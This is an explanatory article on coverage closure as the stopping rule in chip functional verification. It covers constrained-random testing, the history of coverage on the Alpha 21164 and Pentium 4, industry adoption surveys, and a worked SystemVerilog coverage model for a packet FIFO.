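# Coverage closure as the stopping rule in chip functional verification

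## What functional verification is and why it needs a rule for stopping

In functional verification, engineers check that a chip's logic does what its specification requires. They do this before the chip is manufactured, mostly in simulation, by feeding inputs to a computer model of the chip and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. No team can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so someone has to decide when to stop. The usual rule is coverage closure. The team lists the situations that its tests must produce, measures how much of the list the tests have hit, and releases the design once it has closed or explained every gap. AI developers face a similar decision about their evaluation suites, the sets of tests they use to judge a system's capabilities or safety.

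### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification, which describes what the chip must do but not how. Engineers add detail in steps until a factory can build it. InformIT's *Does Your Design Meet Its Specs?*, a chapter from a textbook on hardware verification, gives the order: functional specification, algorithmic description, register-transfer level, gate netlist, transistor netlist, layout. Register-transfer level, or RTL, is source code in a language such as Verilog. It describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements from one clock tick to the next, and what logic acts on the data along the way. It looks much like a computer program, and a simulator can run it. The RTL of Intel's Pentium 4, a desktop processor with 42 million transistors that went on sale in November 2000, was more than a million lines long.

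Software tools translate the RTL into a netlist (a list of components and the wires between them) and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory prints on silicon. Tapeout is the release of the finished design to the factory.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, and each has its own check. Tools can establish that a gate netlist is equivalent to another version of the same circuit. Functional verification checks the RTL against the specification, which is harder because specifications are usually written in prose that people can misread. Verification engineers therefore work out their own approach from the specification. If they followed the designer's reasoning, they would make the same mistakes, according to InformIT. A typical project has as many verification engineers as designers, and sometimes twice as many. InformIT puts verification at around 70% of the development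 cycle, while Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers and managers, puts it at roughly half of project time.

Manufacturing test is separate from design verification. According to O'Reilly's *Behavioral Test and Verification*, manufacturing test answers the question "Was the IC fabricated correctly?" and design verification answers "Was the IC designed correctly?" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip). Manufacturing test looks for physical defects such as a broken wire. It assumes the design is correct, as O'Reilly's *Design for Test Tools* points out, and the factory has to repeat it on every part. A logic error in the design is in every copy of the chip, but if the factory reproduces that design perfectly, every chip will pass.

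### What a late mistake costs

Before tapeout, an engineer fixes a logic bug by editing the RTL and rerunning the tests. Finding the cause is also comparatively easy, since a simulator can record any signal's value at any moment. Intel's engineers filed 7,855 logic bugs against the Pentium 4 before tapeout.

After tapeout, the chip's logic exists as a set of masks, the stencils the factory uses to print each layer. Changing the logic takes new masks and another manufacturing round, which engineers call a respin. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* put the price of a full mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the older 90 to 45 nanometer processes, above $1 million at 28 nanometers and above $10 million at 7, and expected it to approach $40 million at 3. Engineers can sometimes reuse part of the set for small repairs.

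Time is often the worse loss. Even on the Pentium 4, which went well, Intel taped out in December 1999, had the first packaged parts in January and took until October to qualify the chip for production. Engineers debugging silicon can no longer observe every signal, and one bug can hide others. InformIT also lists late products, lost revenue and a smaller market share among the consequences. A bug escape is a design fault that verification misses and someone finds only in silicon or later. If customers already own the chip, the manufacturer may have to recall it.

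Most projects go through at least one respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on fixed-design chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufacturing round was fit for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, which Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described as the lowest in two decades. Comparisons with earlier years are not very reliable, because the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used a consistent method, but first-silicon success depends on more than functional verification. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, and respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security.

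### One constrained-random test from start to finish

In a directed test, an engineer chooses each input and works out the right result by hand. Directed tests check only the situations engineers thought of, so large designs depend heavily on constrained-random tests, in which a program picks inputs at random within rules that keep them legal and useful.

Ibex, a small open-source processor core, is a convenient example because its developers publish everything. It runs RISC-V, an open instruction set, and is part of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. A testbench is the simulation environment that drives inputs into a design and checks its outputs, and the design inside it is called the design under test. According to Ibex's documentation, a test runs as follows.

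First, a generator produces a random program. In *Rolling the Dice with Random Instructions is the Safe Bet on RISC-V*, Davidmann, Moore and colleagues describe three levels of randomness in the generator that Google wrote and Ibex uses. It varies the operands of single instructions, then the order of instructions and their dependence on one another, and then the setting they run in, such as privilege modes and how memory pages are organized. The constraints matter as much as the randomness, because a string of random bits would mostly be gibberish that the processor rejects at once.

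The testbench loads the compiled program into a simulated memory, and the simulator starts running the Ibex RTL. Each time the core requests an instruction or a piece of data, the testbench responds after a random delay, and it can return an error instead. It can also raise interrupts, which are signals that outside devices use to request service from the processor. Two runs of the same program can therefore test the core under quite different conditions.

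Meanwhile, a checker decides whether the core behaved correctly. The program isn't known in advance, so the checker can't rely on precomputed answers. Ibex's developers instead use Spike, a separate software simulator of RISC-V, as the reference, or "golden", model. The testbench passes Spike the instructions that Ibex executes and the interrupts and memory errors that Ibex encounters. It then compares Ibex with Spike on the result of every instruction and every memory access, and any mismatch fails the test.

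The outside events make this harder. Ibex's *Verification* page describes a simpler scheme that compares the two logs after the run. This doesn't work when there are interrupts, because the reference log contains nothing from the interrupt handler, so the scheme falls back to comparing only the final register values. A core that made an error partway through but ended with the right values would still pass.

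After a test fails, an engineer has to reproduce the failure. Random tests allow this because the random number generator starts from a number called a seed. *Improving Constrained Random Testing by Achieving Simulation Verification Goals through Objective Functions* describes the usual arrangement, in which one seed at the start determines every random choice in the simulation. The engineer reruns the test with that seed, records the signals and looks for the fault. However, *UVM Random Stability* points out that once somebody edits the design or the testbench, the old seed may generate a different scenario, and the bug may seem to vanish even though nobody has fixed it.

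After a pass, the simulator takes a new seed and the process repeats with another program. Teams run these tests repeatedly, often nightly, in large batches called regressions, with new seeds each time. OpenTitan's methodology guide sets 100 seeds per random test per night, a number it describes as arbitrary.

### Why nobody can test everything

A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, because each number can take 2^64 values. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would take roughly 10^22 years to check them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Even for two 32-bit numbers, which have 2^64 possible pairs, the same machine would take 585 years.

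That circuit has no memory, but a processor's response also depends on what it has stored from earlier instructions. Every stored bit doubles the number of conceivable states, so a design with 1,000 bits of storage has 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301. Many can never occur in operation, but working out which ones is hard. Adjustable settings multiply the work again. Ibex's *Verification Overview* says that the core has too many possible configurations to verify them all, so its developers aim for closure on a chosen few.

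The Pentium 4 project shows how much a well-funded team can simulate. Intel kept several thousand computers busy around the clock. On the better machines, the full-chip model ran at three to five clock cycles per second, so simulating one second of a 1 GHz processor's operation would take one computer between six and eleven years. Models of single sections of the chip ran faster. By tapeout, the pool was simulating five to six billion cycles a week, and the project's total had reached 2.384 × 10^11 cycles. A 1 GHz chip runs that many cycles in just under four minutes. (Intel's engineers put it at two minutes, which is too low.) The first chips on sale ran at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz, so a customer's computer ran more cycles in its first three minutes than Intel had simulated by tapeout. If every simulated cycle had tested a different pair of 64-bit operands, the project would have covered a fraction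 of about 7 × 10^-28 of the possible pairs.

Faster equipment doesn't change the conclusion. Siemens (2026), which sells such equipment, announced in April that it and NVIDIA had run tens of trillions of cycles in a few days by loading a design into FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure. Siemens also said that simulation can run at most a few billion cycles in a practical amount of time. Even a hundred trillion cycles, at one input pair per cycle, would cover only about 3 × 10^-25 of the multiplier's inputs.

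Untried inputs matter because, although they mostly behave like the tried ones, a few do not. One bug in the Pentium 4's multiplier set a rounding bit wrongly for certain operands in one rounding mode. Purely random operands would have hit the condition about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts, so at six billion attempts a week the expected wait is about 1.6 billion years. Slobodová, Davis and colleagues (2011), in *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation*, report a still rarer bug from the processor maker Centaur, in an adder that gave a wrong answer, at one level of precision, for exactly one pair of numbers. Engineers found both bugs through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design satisfies a stated property for all permitted inputs. Centaur's proof took less than an hour to run.

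### When to stop

A team that uses only directed tests writes a list of tests and is finished when every test on it exists and passes. Everyone can see when the list is complete, even if it is a poor list.

A random test generator removes that end. If a hundred seeds all pass one night, engineers can run another hundred the next, and they won't run out before the project is over. Each new seed might expose a bug or only repeat what earlier seeds tested, and a pass doesn't show whether the seed tested anything new. An engineer writing for Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, recalls a typo in a subtraction circuit that survived repeated inspection and a great many test cases. Random tests eventually caught it, which the engineer attributed to luck and to running them for long enough. Nobody could have known from the tests beforehand how long that would be, and OpenTitan's guide raises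 the same question: "When are we done testing?"

Engineers have several ways to decide when to stop verification. One is to stop when time or money runs out. Narain, who heads the verification company Real Intent, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Complete?* that the decision ultimately comes down to resources and schedule. A team can also stop at the end of its test list, if it is willing to set the number of random runs arbitrarily, or when the rate of new bugs has fallen low enough. Proof would be the best basis for stopping where it is feasible, but Intel had more than 10,000 proofs for the Pentium 4 and was still far from proving the entire design. The remaining option is coverage, which measures what the tests have exercised, regardless of how many tests there were.

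Coverage comes in several kinds. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines, branches, conditions, signal toggles and state transitions that the tests exercised. For functional coverage, engineers list situations from the specification and measure the share that the tests produced. Each situation, such as "the core received a division by zero", is called a bin. A cross combines two or more lists of bins, such as every type of instruction with every type of interrupt. Assertion coverage records which rules built into the design, such as "every request gets a reply within ten cycles", the tests triggered and checked.

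A project's coverage model is the set of items it has chosen to count, and an item that no test has hit is a coverage hole. The team can fill a hole with more tests or leave it open under a waiver, which is a written, reviewed reason for doing so. Coverage closure is the point at which the team has hit or waived every item. Sign-off, the formal decision that verification is sufficient for tapeout, usually requires more than closure. Pete Hardee of Cadence, also speaking to Semiconductor Engineering, defines sign-off as reaching a set level of coverage with no failing checkers.

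People in the field disagree about whether coverage alone can determine when to stop. OpenTitan's guide holds that only coverage can show when testing is done. In *Achieving Functional Verification Closure*, Anderson considers the decision to tape out a judgment call every time, based on measures of thoroughness, the number and complexity of bugs still turning up, and experience. OpenTitan's rule also depends on judgment, because engineers choose what goes into the coverage model and which holes to waive. A team that follows the rule strictly makes many of these judgments earlier, when it lists what to cover.

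## How coverage became the working definition of verified enough

Processor makers ran random tests for years before they could say what those tests exercised. They began to measure coverage to find out, and at first they used it mainly to write better tests. Coverage became a criterion for tapeout as companies built it into tools, languages and standards.

### The Alpha 21164

*I'm Done Simulating; Now What?* (Kantrowitz and Noack, 1996) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, verified the Alpha 21164 processor. The company had by then used random tests for more than seven years. The chip could start four instructions at once and complete them out of order, and it worked with three levels of cache, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The team wrote six random test generators, one for the whole architecture and five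 for particular sections of the chip. A generator could make several events happen at once in combinations that an engineer would be unlikely to think of.

Digital's team checked the results by comparing the chip with a reference model, much as Ibex's developers do, and by adding assertion checkers, pieces of code that detect when the simulated design breaks a rule. The engineers still had to work out what the tests were doing, because they knew little more than which section each generator targeted. They assumed that untested logic often contains bugs, so they looked for logic the tests had missed.

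The simulator wrote a record of selected signals to disk, and separate programs later searched it for events of interest. One program counted how often each of seven cache commands had coincided with each of five cache states. Of the 35 combinations, 24 had occurred more than 100 times and ten could not occur. The remaining combination had occurred four times although the design's rules forbade it, and the engineers investigated and found a design bug. Another program measured how long the surrounding system took to acknowledge a command. Out of 1,572 acknowledgments, two came after two clock cycles and none after one, so the team changed the generator's settings to produce one-cycle delays.

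Kantrowitz and Noack give another example from the chip's adjustable settings, which the tests also chose at random. With 64-byte cache blocks, the tests had used all 13 clock ratios thousands of times each. With 32-byte blocks, they had never used four of the ratios and had used a fifth only twice. When an engineer found a gap like this, they went back to the scripts that picked the settings. Changing the scripts to reach untried events usually turned up more bugs, which is good evidence for the team's assumption about untested logic.

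Counting combinations raised the question "what is enough?" The team faced this question when testing traps, the events that make a processor interrupt a program to handle something exceptional, such as an arithmetic error. Each trap had to occur by itself, and each pair of traps had to occur close together, but it was unclear whether every set of three should too. With n kinds of trap, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. A chip with 20 kinds would have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million combinations of all sizes.

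Digital's goal was "good" coverage of single traps and pairs. The engineers sometimes looked at larger combinations but didn't try to cover them all. They chose this goal to limit the work, even though bugs can depend on three conditions as easily as on two, and at least one bug that reached silicon needed a larger combination.

The team also considered fault simulation, a technique from manufacturing test in which engineers simulate a physical defect, such as a wire stuck at 0, and check whether the tests detect it. They decided against it because it takes a lot of computing and a stuck wire is a poor model of a designer's mistake.

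### General tools and the e language

Digital had a library of analysis routines for standard cases, but much of its coverage work was specific to one chip. Engineers at IBM separated the list of things to count from the program that counts them. Grinwald and colleagues published the method in 1998 as "user-defined coverage", and IBM applied for a patent in the same period. *Coverage measurement tool for user defined coverage models*, the patent by Malka, Gluska and colleagues, calls the items on the list "tasks". The user defines the coverage model, and the tool measures and reports on the tasks according to that definition. One tool could therefore serve many designs, and engineers no longer had to write a new analysis program for each new concern.

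It also became easy to define more coverage tasks than anyone could review. By 2006 IBM's researchers were working on ways to analyze the coverage reports. *Advanced analysis techniques for cross product coverage* (2006) describes the analysis of large models as "intimidating and time-consuming" and offers ways to find uncovered or lightly covered areas automatically.

Meanwhile the start-up Verisity was selling e, a language for writing testbenches. *Verification, coverage and maximization*, an essay from the autonomous-vehicle testing company Foretellix, explains how engineers use such a language. They write the coverage model in the same place as the constraints on the random inputs. In the model, they specify the event that triggers a sample, the values to record, how to group them, and which combinations can never appear. The tool merges the results of many runs and shows them against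 the sections of the verification plan. The team can use the same numbers to track progress and to choose new tests.

The essay's example is an arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers, with a limit of a million simulated operations. If the generator draws the numbers uniformly, each has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being zero, and the chance of seeing even one zero in all million operations is about 1 in 2,150. Foretellix says coverage should be "a reflection of our fears," and zero and the largest and smallest numbers the unit can hold are among the first inputs an engineer would worry about. The engineer therefore gives each of these a bin and adjusts the generator until it fills them all.

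Engineers called this way of working coverage-driven verification. *A Study in Coverage-Driven Test Generation* (1999) reports an early trial on a modern processor. The researchers used the coverage of a formal model, a mathematical description of part of the design, to specify their tests. These tests covered about 50% more state transitions than tests from existing methods, with less than a third of the instructions, though they did not necessarily find more bugs. By 2005 the trade press treated the approach as normal. EE Times' *Coverage is the heart of verification* (2005) said that every verification technique needs coverage metrics, partly to help determine when a design is ready for tapeout.

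### The Pentium 4

Intel's Pentium 4 team used coverage on a far larger scale. By tapeout in December 1999, it was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions inside single units and more than 250,000 that involved several units. Tests had hit almost 90% of the unit-level conditions and 75% of the inter-unit ones, leaving more than 300,000 conditions unhit, or about 11% of the total.

Under a strict closure rule, the team would have had to hit or waive each of those roughly 310,000 conditions, some of which may have been impossible to reach. Intel's engineers described cycles run, coverage gained and bugs found, taken together, as a first-order gauge of the model's health and its readiness for tapeout.

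The numbers are more informative when read together. A week with few new bugs is reassuring if the tests reached many new conditions, but much less so if they repeated old ones. A large number of cycles with no new coverage suggests that the generators need new settings. The Intel team also wrote and reviewed a long list of other tapeout criteria more than a year ahead, because its engineers had learned from experience not to leave this until tapeout was close.

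Intel's architecture team had written more than 12,000 new tests to explore everything the instruction set allowed. The engineers then measured how well these tests covered the microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out a processor's more complicated instructions, and found that the tests had taken fewer than 10% of the paths through it.

Because the full-chip model ran so slowly, the test writers had arranged memory to avoid time-consuming events such as page faults, which occur when a program tries to use data that isn't in memory. Many of the unused paths existed to handle those events. The team changed its tests and tools to trigger them and found several bugs in logic that had never been tested. Every test could have passed each night without revealing this gap.

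### Languages and standards

In the 2000s, measuring functional coverage spread from specialist tools into the industry's main language. Gadde, Kumari and Kumar explain in *Effective Design Verification* (2024) that SystemVerilog extended Verilog with object-oriented programming, constrained-random generation and functional coverage. An engineer declares a "coverpoint" for each value worth tracking and groups related coverpoints in a "covergroup", and the simulator counts how often each value occurs. A team that already wrote its design in Verilog could measure functional coverage without adopting a separate language.

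The Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a library of SystemVerilog building blocks for testbenches, followed at the start of the 2010s. The IEEE first issued it as a standard in 2017 and revised it in 2020. According to *Reusable Verification Components for High-Energy Physics readout ASICs* (2024), UVM combines random inputs, coverage analysis and reusable parts, and functional coverage provides the answer to "When are we done verifying?"

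However, *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (2024), written by engineers who worked on chips for a detector at CERN, reports that test scenarios and coverage code are specific to each chip and hard to reuse on another. UVM provides the tools for measuring coverage, but each team still has to decide which behaviors to include.

Large projects also collect coverage from several tools, often made by different vendors. The Unified Coverage Interoperability Standard (UCIS) gives those tools a common way to store and exchange results. A common format also matters for formal verification. *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification* describes how the need for coverage information like that from simulation grew as more teams adopted formal tools, partly because engineers wanted to judge how effective their proofs were.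 Managers had come to expect coverage as evidence, even from formal verification, which doesn't run tests.

Vendors now build products around such databases. The industry site SemiWiki describes a Siemens tool, Questa One, that merges several kinds of coverage in a UCIS-compliant database, looks for gaps and generates tests to fill them. SemiWiki credits the tool with reaching closure with 500 times fewer tests, but that figure comes from promotional material.

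The practice doesn't depend on SystemVerilog. Gadde and colleagues wrote the same coverage models in SystemVerilog and in Python for three small designs and got similar coverage: 100% for an arithmetic unit and for an analog-to-digital converter, and 85.48% for a bus interface. The Python versions ran more slowly.

### How many projects use it

The best record of adoption is the survey series that Siemens now runs. These are the shares of projects, leaving aside those that target FPGAs, that used each technique in the early surveys:

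| Technique | 2007 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained-random simulation | 41% | 69% | – |
| Functional coverage | 40% | 69% | 66% |
| Code coverage | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Assertions | 37% | 72% | 63% |

The figures for 2007 and 2010 come from Siemens' *Part 9* (2011) and those for 2012 from Siemens' *Part 10* (2013). Constrained-random testing and functional coverage rose together. Harry Foster, who has long led the surveys, thinks the rise in constrained-random testing helped cause the rise in functional coverage, because random simulation isn't effective without functional coverage. Tech Design Forums' *The ‘What’, ‘When’, and ‘How Much’ of functional coverage* made the same point in 2006, comparing random testing without functional coverage to "shooting blind".

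The jump to 69% is probably overstated. In *Trends in Functional Verification*, his report on the 2016 survey, Foster explains that the 2010 responses were dominated by one mailing list, whose members worked on more advanced projects with more mature verification. He dropped the 2010 figures from his adoption trends. The 2012 sample was better balanced, and its 66% for functional coverage is still a large rise in five years. The 66% may also be somewhat high. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, published by Siemens' own training site, Verification Academy, notes that until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists that included the site's members.

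The 2014 survey found that constrained-random use was leveling off. Siemens attributed this to the difficulty of applying random tests, which work well on a block or subsystem, to a whole system-on-chip with several processors and their software. In 2016 the use of code coverage and constrained-random testing seemed to decline slightly, but Foster put this down to a larger number of very small designs in the sample.

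By 2018 most projects shared a common set of simulation techniques, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, and Siemens' *Part 9* on the 2022 survey found that adoption of these techniques had been flat over the past few studies. So the 2012 percentages are probably still a fair guide to the share of projects that use coverage. Foster reports in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* that SystemVerilog kept spreading until 2016, when it leveled off at about 75% of projects, and that UVM was the most common testbench library and still growing in 2020.

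In the 2026 survey reported in Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, and coverage modeling and analysis was among the leading uses. Only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work.

Teams can measure coverage without using it as a sign-off criterion. Siemens found that coverage became more important for sign-off between 2007 and 2012, while other criteria became less important. Yet Jim O'Connor's *Spec + RTL + Coverage = Success* cites slides from the same 2012 survey in which only 25% of teams used functional coverage as a sign-off criterion. If the survey figures are right, well over half of the teams that collected functional coverage used it for something else, presumably to steer their tests.

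### Why teams preferred it to other measures

O'Connor, who founded a company that sells coverage software, also tells how a chip start-up came to adopt the rule in the years before SystemVerilog. After fixing its early problems, the team ran random tests for a couple of months before it found another bug. It kept testing while the factory made the chip and found no more bugs. The design was in excellent shape by the bug-rate criterion, but soon after the chip arrived, the engineers found a bug that made one of its features unusable.

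For later designs, the team required full functional coverage of each module and of the whole system, and O'Connor reports no functional bugs in those chips. This is one company's experience, and the later chips were easier to verify because they reused modules the team had already validated. But it shows the weakness of a falling bug rate, which can mean either that few bugs remain or that the tests have stopped reaching new places.

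Coverage helps to tell these apart, and it has a natural end. Foretellix separates measures for which "100%" is meaningful from those for which more is better, such as how different each new test is from earlier ones. Cycles and random seeds also have no total to reach, but a list of bins is finite, so a manager can ask how much of it is left.

Coverage also let managers compare one week with the next. An article on the industry site Design & Reuse recommends charting each feature's progress and having the team explain any feature that falls behind expectation. It calls the measure objective because the tool produces the numbers, so they "cannot be manipulated". The tool's count can't be, but an engineer can still raise the percentage by deleting a difficult bin from the list. Honest changes to the list also make weeks harder to compare. A team that finds a bug may realize that it needs more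 bins, and adding them lowers the percentage even though the testing is no worse.

The most practical advantage of coverage is that a hole suggests the next test. Digital's engineers could not have learned from a falling bug rate that they were missing one-cycle acknowledgments, nor could Intel's have learned that their tests never caused page faults.

### Early objections

Engineers knew from the start that coverage measures activity. Kantrowitz and Noack had little confidence in toggle coverage, which records whether each signal has changed between 0 and 1, because a signal can change without the logic around it doing any useful work. Digital's team used the metric only to find large areas of the chip that the tests had left idle.

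Other metrics have similar gaps. A second article on Design & Reuse points out that tests can reach 100% functional coverage without exercising some of the code, and 100% code coverage without exercising unusual cases. It recommends combining both metrics with assertion coverage. Foretellix considers even full code coverage a weak sign of quality, because a design can reach it even if somebody forgot to implement half of the functions. Missing functions have no code that could be counted as uncovered.

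A coverage percentage also depends on how finely the engineers divide the possibilities. For the arithmetic unit that reached 100%, Gadde and colleagues list three bins for the range of each 32-bit operand and a single bin for all eight operation codes. If that bin works in the usual way, one addition would fill it. Such a simple model is reasonable for a paper that compares languages, but reaching 100% on this list would be weak evidence that a product was ready.

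The most serious objection to coverage is that it doesn't measure correctness. A simulator records that a situation occurred whether or not anything checked the result, so a team could switch off every checker and get the same coverage figure. On the Alpha 21164, assertion checkers, including those for the caches, detected 43% of the bugs, and comparisons with the reference model detected another 25%. Digital's breakdown does not list coverage analysis separately. Coverage analysis helped indirectly, because a checker can catch a fault only after a test has triggered it.

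## Building a coverage model from code, functional and assertion coverage

A packet FIFO (first in, first out) can illustrate how to build a coverage model from code, functional and assertion coverage. It is a buffer between a producer and a consumer, and packets leave it in the order they arrived. Suppose it holds up to 16 packets of 64 to 1,518 bytes each, and must refuse a packet if the buffer is full or the packet's header is faulty.

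### Code coverage

Part of the FIFO's RTL might look like this:

```systemverilog
drop = 0;
if (full || bad_header)
  drop = 1;
```

Statement coverage counts the statements that ran. If a test offers a good packet to a full FIFO, all three statements run and statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. The `if` condition has been true but never false, so branch coverage is 50%. Statement coverage can't show this gap because the RTL has no `else` statement that the test could fail to run.

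A second test offers a good packet to a FIFO with free space and brings branch coverage to 100%. Neither test used a faulty header, though, so the header check could still be broken. Condition coverage exposes this gap. Edelman's *COVERGATE* counts an input to a condition as covered only if the input could control the result and the result took both values. In the FIFO, `bad_header` controls the result only while `full` is 0, so the team needs a third test with a faulty header and free space.

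| Tests run so far | Statement | Branch | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIFO, good header | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Also free space, good header | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Also free space, faulty header | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same coverage term can refer to different measures. OpenTitan's guide defines condition coverage as tracking all combinations of the inputs. By that definition, the three tests reach only 75%, because none of them offered a faulty header to a full FIFO.

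Expression coverage is closely related to condition coverage. The tool builds a truth table for an expression and counts how often each row occurs. In Edelman's example, an AND of four signals was 50% covered because two of the signals had controlled the output in both directions and the other two had not.

The difference between these measures matters even for a single AND gate. OpenTitan's guide describes testing one twice, once with both inputs at 0 and once with both at 1. Every signal takes both values, so the guide counts this as 100% code coverage, although an OR gate would have given the same outputs. Under Edelman's rule for expressions, the two tests would score 0%, because neither input changed the output by itself. The example therefore shows a weakness in line and toggle coverage, but not in every code metric.

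Toggle coverage, which requires every bit to change in both directions, is often impractical to complete. If the FIFO had a 32-bit counter of accepted packets that started at zero, the top bit would first change after 2^31 packets, or about 2.1 billion. OpenTitan's engineers consider 100% toggle coverage across a whole design very difficult and not particularly useful, so they close it only on the input and output ports of the design and of any blocks that have their own testbenches. A port signal that never changes may mean that a block is unconnected.

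Much of a chip's control logic consists of state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of named states. The FIFO could have one for arriving packets:

```systemverilog
case (state)
  IDLE:    if (start) state <= drop ? DISCARD : RECEIVE;
  RECEIVE: if (error)     state <= DISCARD;
           else if (last) state <= IDLE;
  DISCARD: if (last)      state <= IDLE;
endcase
```

State coverage counts the states that tests reached, and transition coverage counts the moves between them. Suppose the tests send some packets that the FIFO accepts and some that it refuses at the start, but none with an error partway through. They reach all three states, so state coverage is 100%. They never go from `RECEIVE` to `DISCARD`, so they make only four of the five possible moves, and transition coverage is 80%. Branch coverage would show the same gap at `if (error)`. According to OpenTitan's guide,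 missed states and transitions almost always appear as missed branches too.

In one of OpenTitan's published reports, tests covered 12 of the 13 counted lines in a FIFO, or 92.31%. The missed line was a continuous assignment, a statement that keeps one signal permanently equal to an expression. According to OpenTitan's guide, line coverage always lists such assignments as covered, so an engineer who relied on the guide would misread the report. In another OpenTitan report, tests covered all 15 lines of the same kind of FIFO in a different configuration.

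Code coverage can't reveal behavior that the designer forgot to write. If the FIFO's designer had forgotten the header check, for example, the condition would be just `if (full)`. The first two tests would then give the faulty design 100% statement, branch and condition coverage, although the correct design needs more tests to reach that level.

### Functional coverage of the packet FIFO

To find the missing header check, an engineer has to start from the specification. AMIQ Consulting's *Functional Coverage Patterns* begins by listing what a FIFO should do: store data until the consumer reads it, report how full it is, recover from a reset, ignore writes when full and reads when empty, and keep up with the fastest permitted traffic. The article also lists the corresponding checks, such as checking that data comes out unchanged and in the right order. *Navigating the Functional Coverage Black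 Hole* recommends planning coverage and checks together, because the person who writes the coverage often doesn't know what the testbench can check.

The engineer then chooses what to measure. For the packet FIFO, three quantities cover much of the risk: the occupancy (how many packets the FIFO holds), the size of the arriving packet, and whether packets have recently been written faster than they were read, or the reverse. The testbench can work out the last by comparing how many packets were accepted and removed over the previous 100 clock cycles, restarting both counts after each reset.

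The moment of sampling matters as much as the choice of signals. If the testbench recorded occupancy on every clock cycle, a FIFO that sat full while the producer was idle would fill the "full" bin, even if no test had covered the risky case of a packet arriving at a full FIFO. The testbench should therefore sample each time the producer offers a packet, whether or not the FIFO accepts it. Litterick's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Coverage* gives a similar example with settings registers. Tests can write ten values to a register while the design uses only one of them, so coverage should record a value when the design uses it. Reads from an empty FIFO need a separate group of bins, sampled on reads.

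The next step is to define the bins, including one each for the smallest and largest legal values. Litterick describes a graphics chip whose tests had never drawn an arc with a length or radius of zero. After a review with the software team, the engineers added bins for these values. This forced them to widen the random inputs, and they found several important bugs.

In SystemVerilog, the engineer could write:

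```systemverilog
covergroup packet_fifo with function sample(
    bit [4:0] level, bit [10:0] size, rate_t rate);

  cp_level: coverpoint level {
    bins empty  = {0};
    bins low    = {[1:3]};
    bins middle = {[4:12]};
    bins high   = {[13:15]};
    bins full   = {16};
    illegal_bins overflow = {[17:31]};
  }
  cp_size: coverpoint size {
    bins shortest = {64};
    bins lower    = {[65:511]};
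    bins upper    = {[512:1517]};
    bins longest  = {1518};
  }
  cp_rate: coverpoint rate;  // WRITES_AHEAD, EVEN, READS_AHEAD

  cp_turn: coverpoint level {
    bins fills  = ([0:15] => 16);
    bins drains = (16 => [0:15]);
  }
  all_three: cross cp_level, cp_size, cp_rate {
    ignore_bins full_reads = binsof(cp_level.full) &&
                    binsof(cp_rate) intersect {READS_AHEAD};
    ignore_bins empty_writes = binsof(cp_level.empty) &&
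                    binsof(cp_rate) intersect {WRITES_AHEAD};
  }
endgroup
```

The coverpoint `cp_turn` contains transition bins, which are hit when consecutive samples occur in a given order. The `fills` bin is hit when one packet arrives while the FIFO has space and the next arrives when it is full. The `drains` bin is hit when the first packet arrives while the FIFO is full and the next arrives when it has space. A design can behave correctly at each level and still fail when moving between them, for example by leaving its "full" flag on after a slot becomes free.

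For `cp_rate`, the simulator creates one bin for each of the three named values. Automatic bins work less well for numbers. Accellera, the standards body behind SystemVerilog, set a default limit of 64 automatic bins in an early draft of the language's coverage chapter. When a range has more values than the limit, the simulator groups them. In an example from Tumbush and Spear (2011), a limit of two puts values 0 to 3 in one bin and 4 to 7 in the other. An 11-bit packet size has 2,048 possible values, so each of the 64 bins would hold 32 of them. Legal packets could reach only 46 of the bins, so coverage would stop at 72%. The smallest legal size, 64, would also share a bin with sizes up to 95, so tests could fill that bin without sending the smallest packet.

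The cross has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 bins, one for each combination of level, packet size and rate. Eight of them are impossible because the FIFO's current occupancy equals its occupancy 100 cycles ago, plus the packets accepted since then, minus the packets removed. If the FIFO is full and reads have outnumbered writes over those 100 cycles, it must have started with more than its capacity of 16 packets. If it is empty and writes have outnumbered reads, it must have started with fewer than zero. Each case rules out four bins, one for each packet size.

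| Item | Bins |
|---|---|
| `cp_level` | 5 |
| `cp_size` | 4 |
| `cp_rate` | 3 |
| `cp_turn` | 2 |
| `all_three` | 60 − 8 = 52 |
| Total | 66 |

`ignore_bins` only removes a combination from the count. `illegal_bins` also marks it as one that must never occur, and engineers can set the simulator to report an error if it does. An engineer who ignores an "impossible" combination therefore needs another check in case a bug produces it. AMIQ Consulting crosses four one-bit flags (empty, almost empty, almost full and full), which gives 16 combinations, and excludes eight of them. One exclusion covers full and empty being on together, and a separate assertion checks that this never happens.

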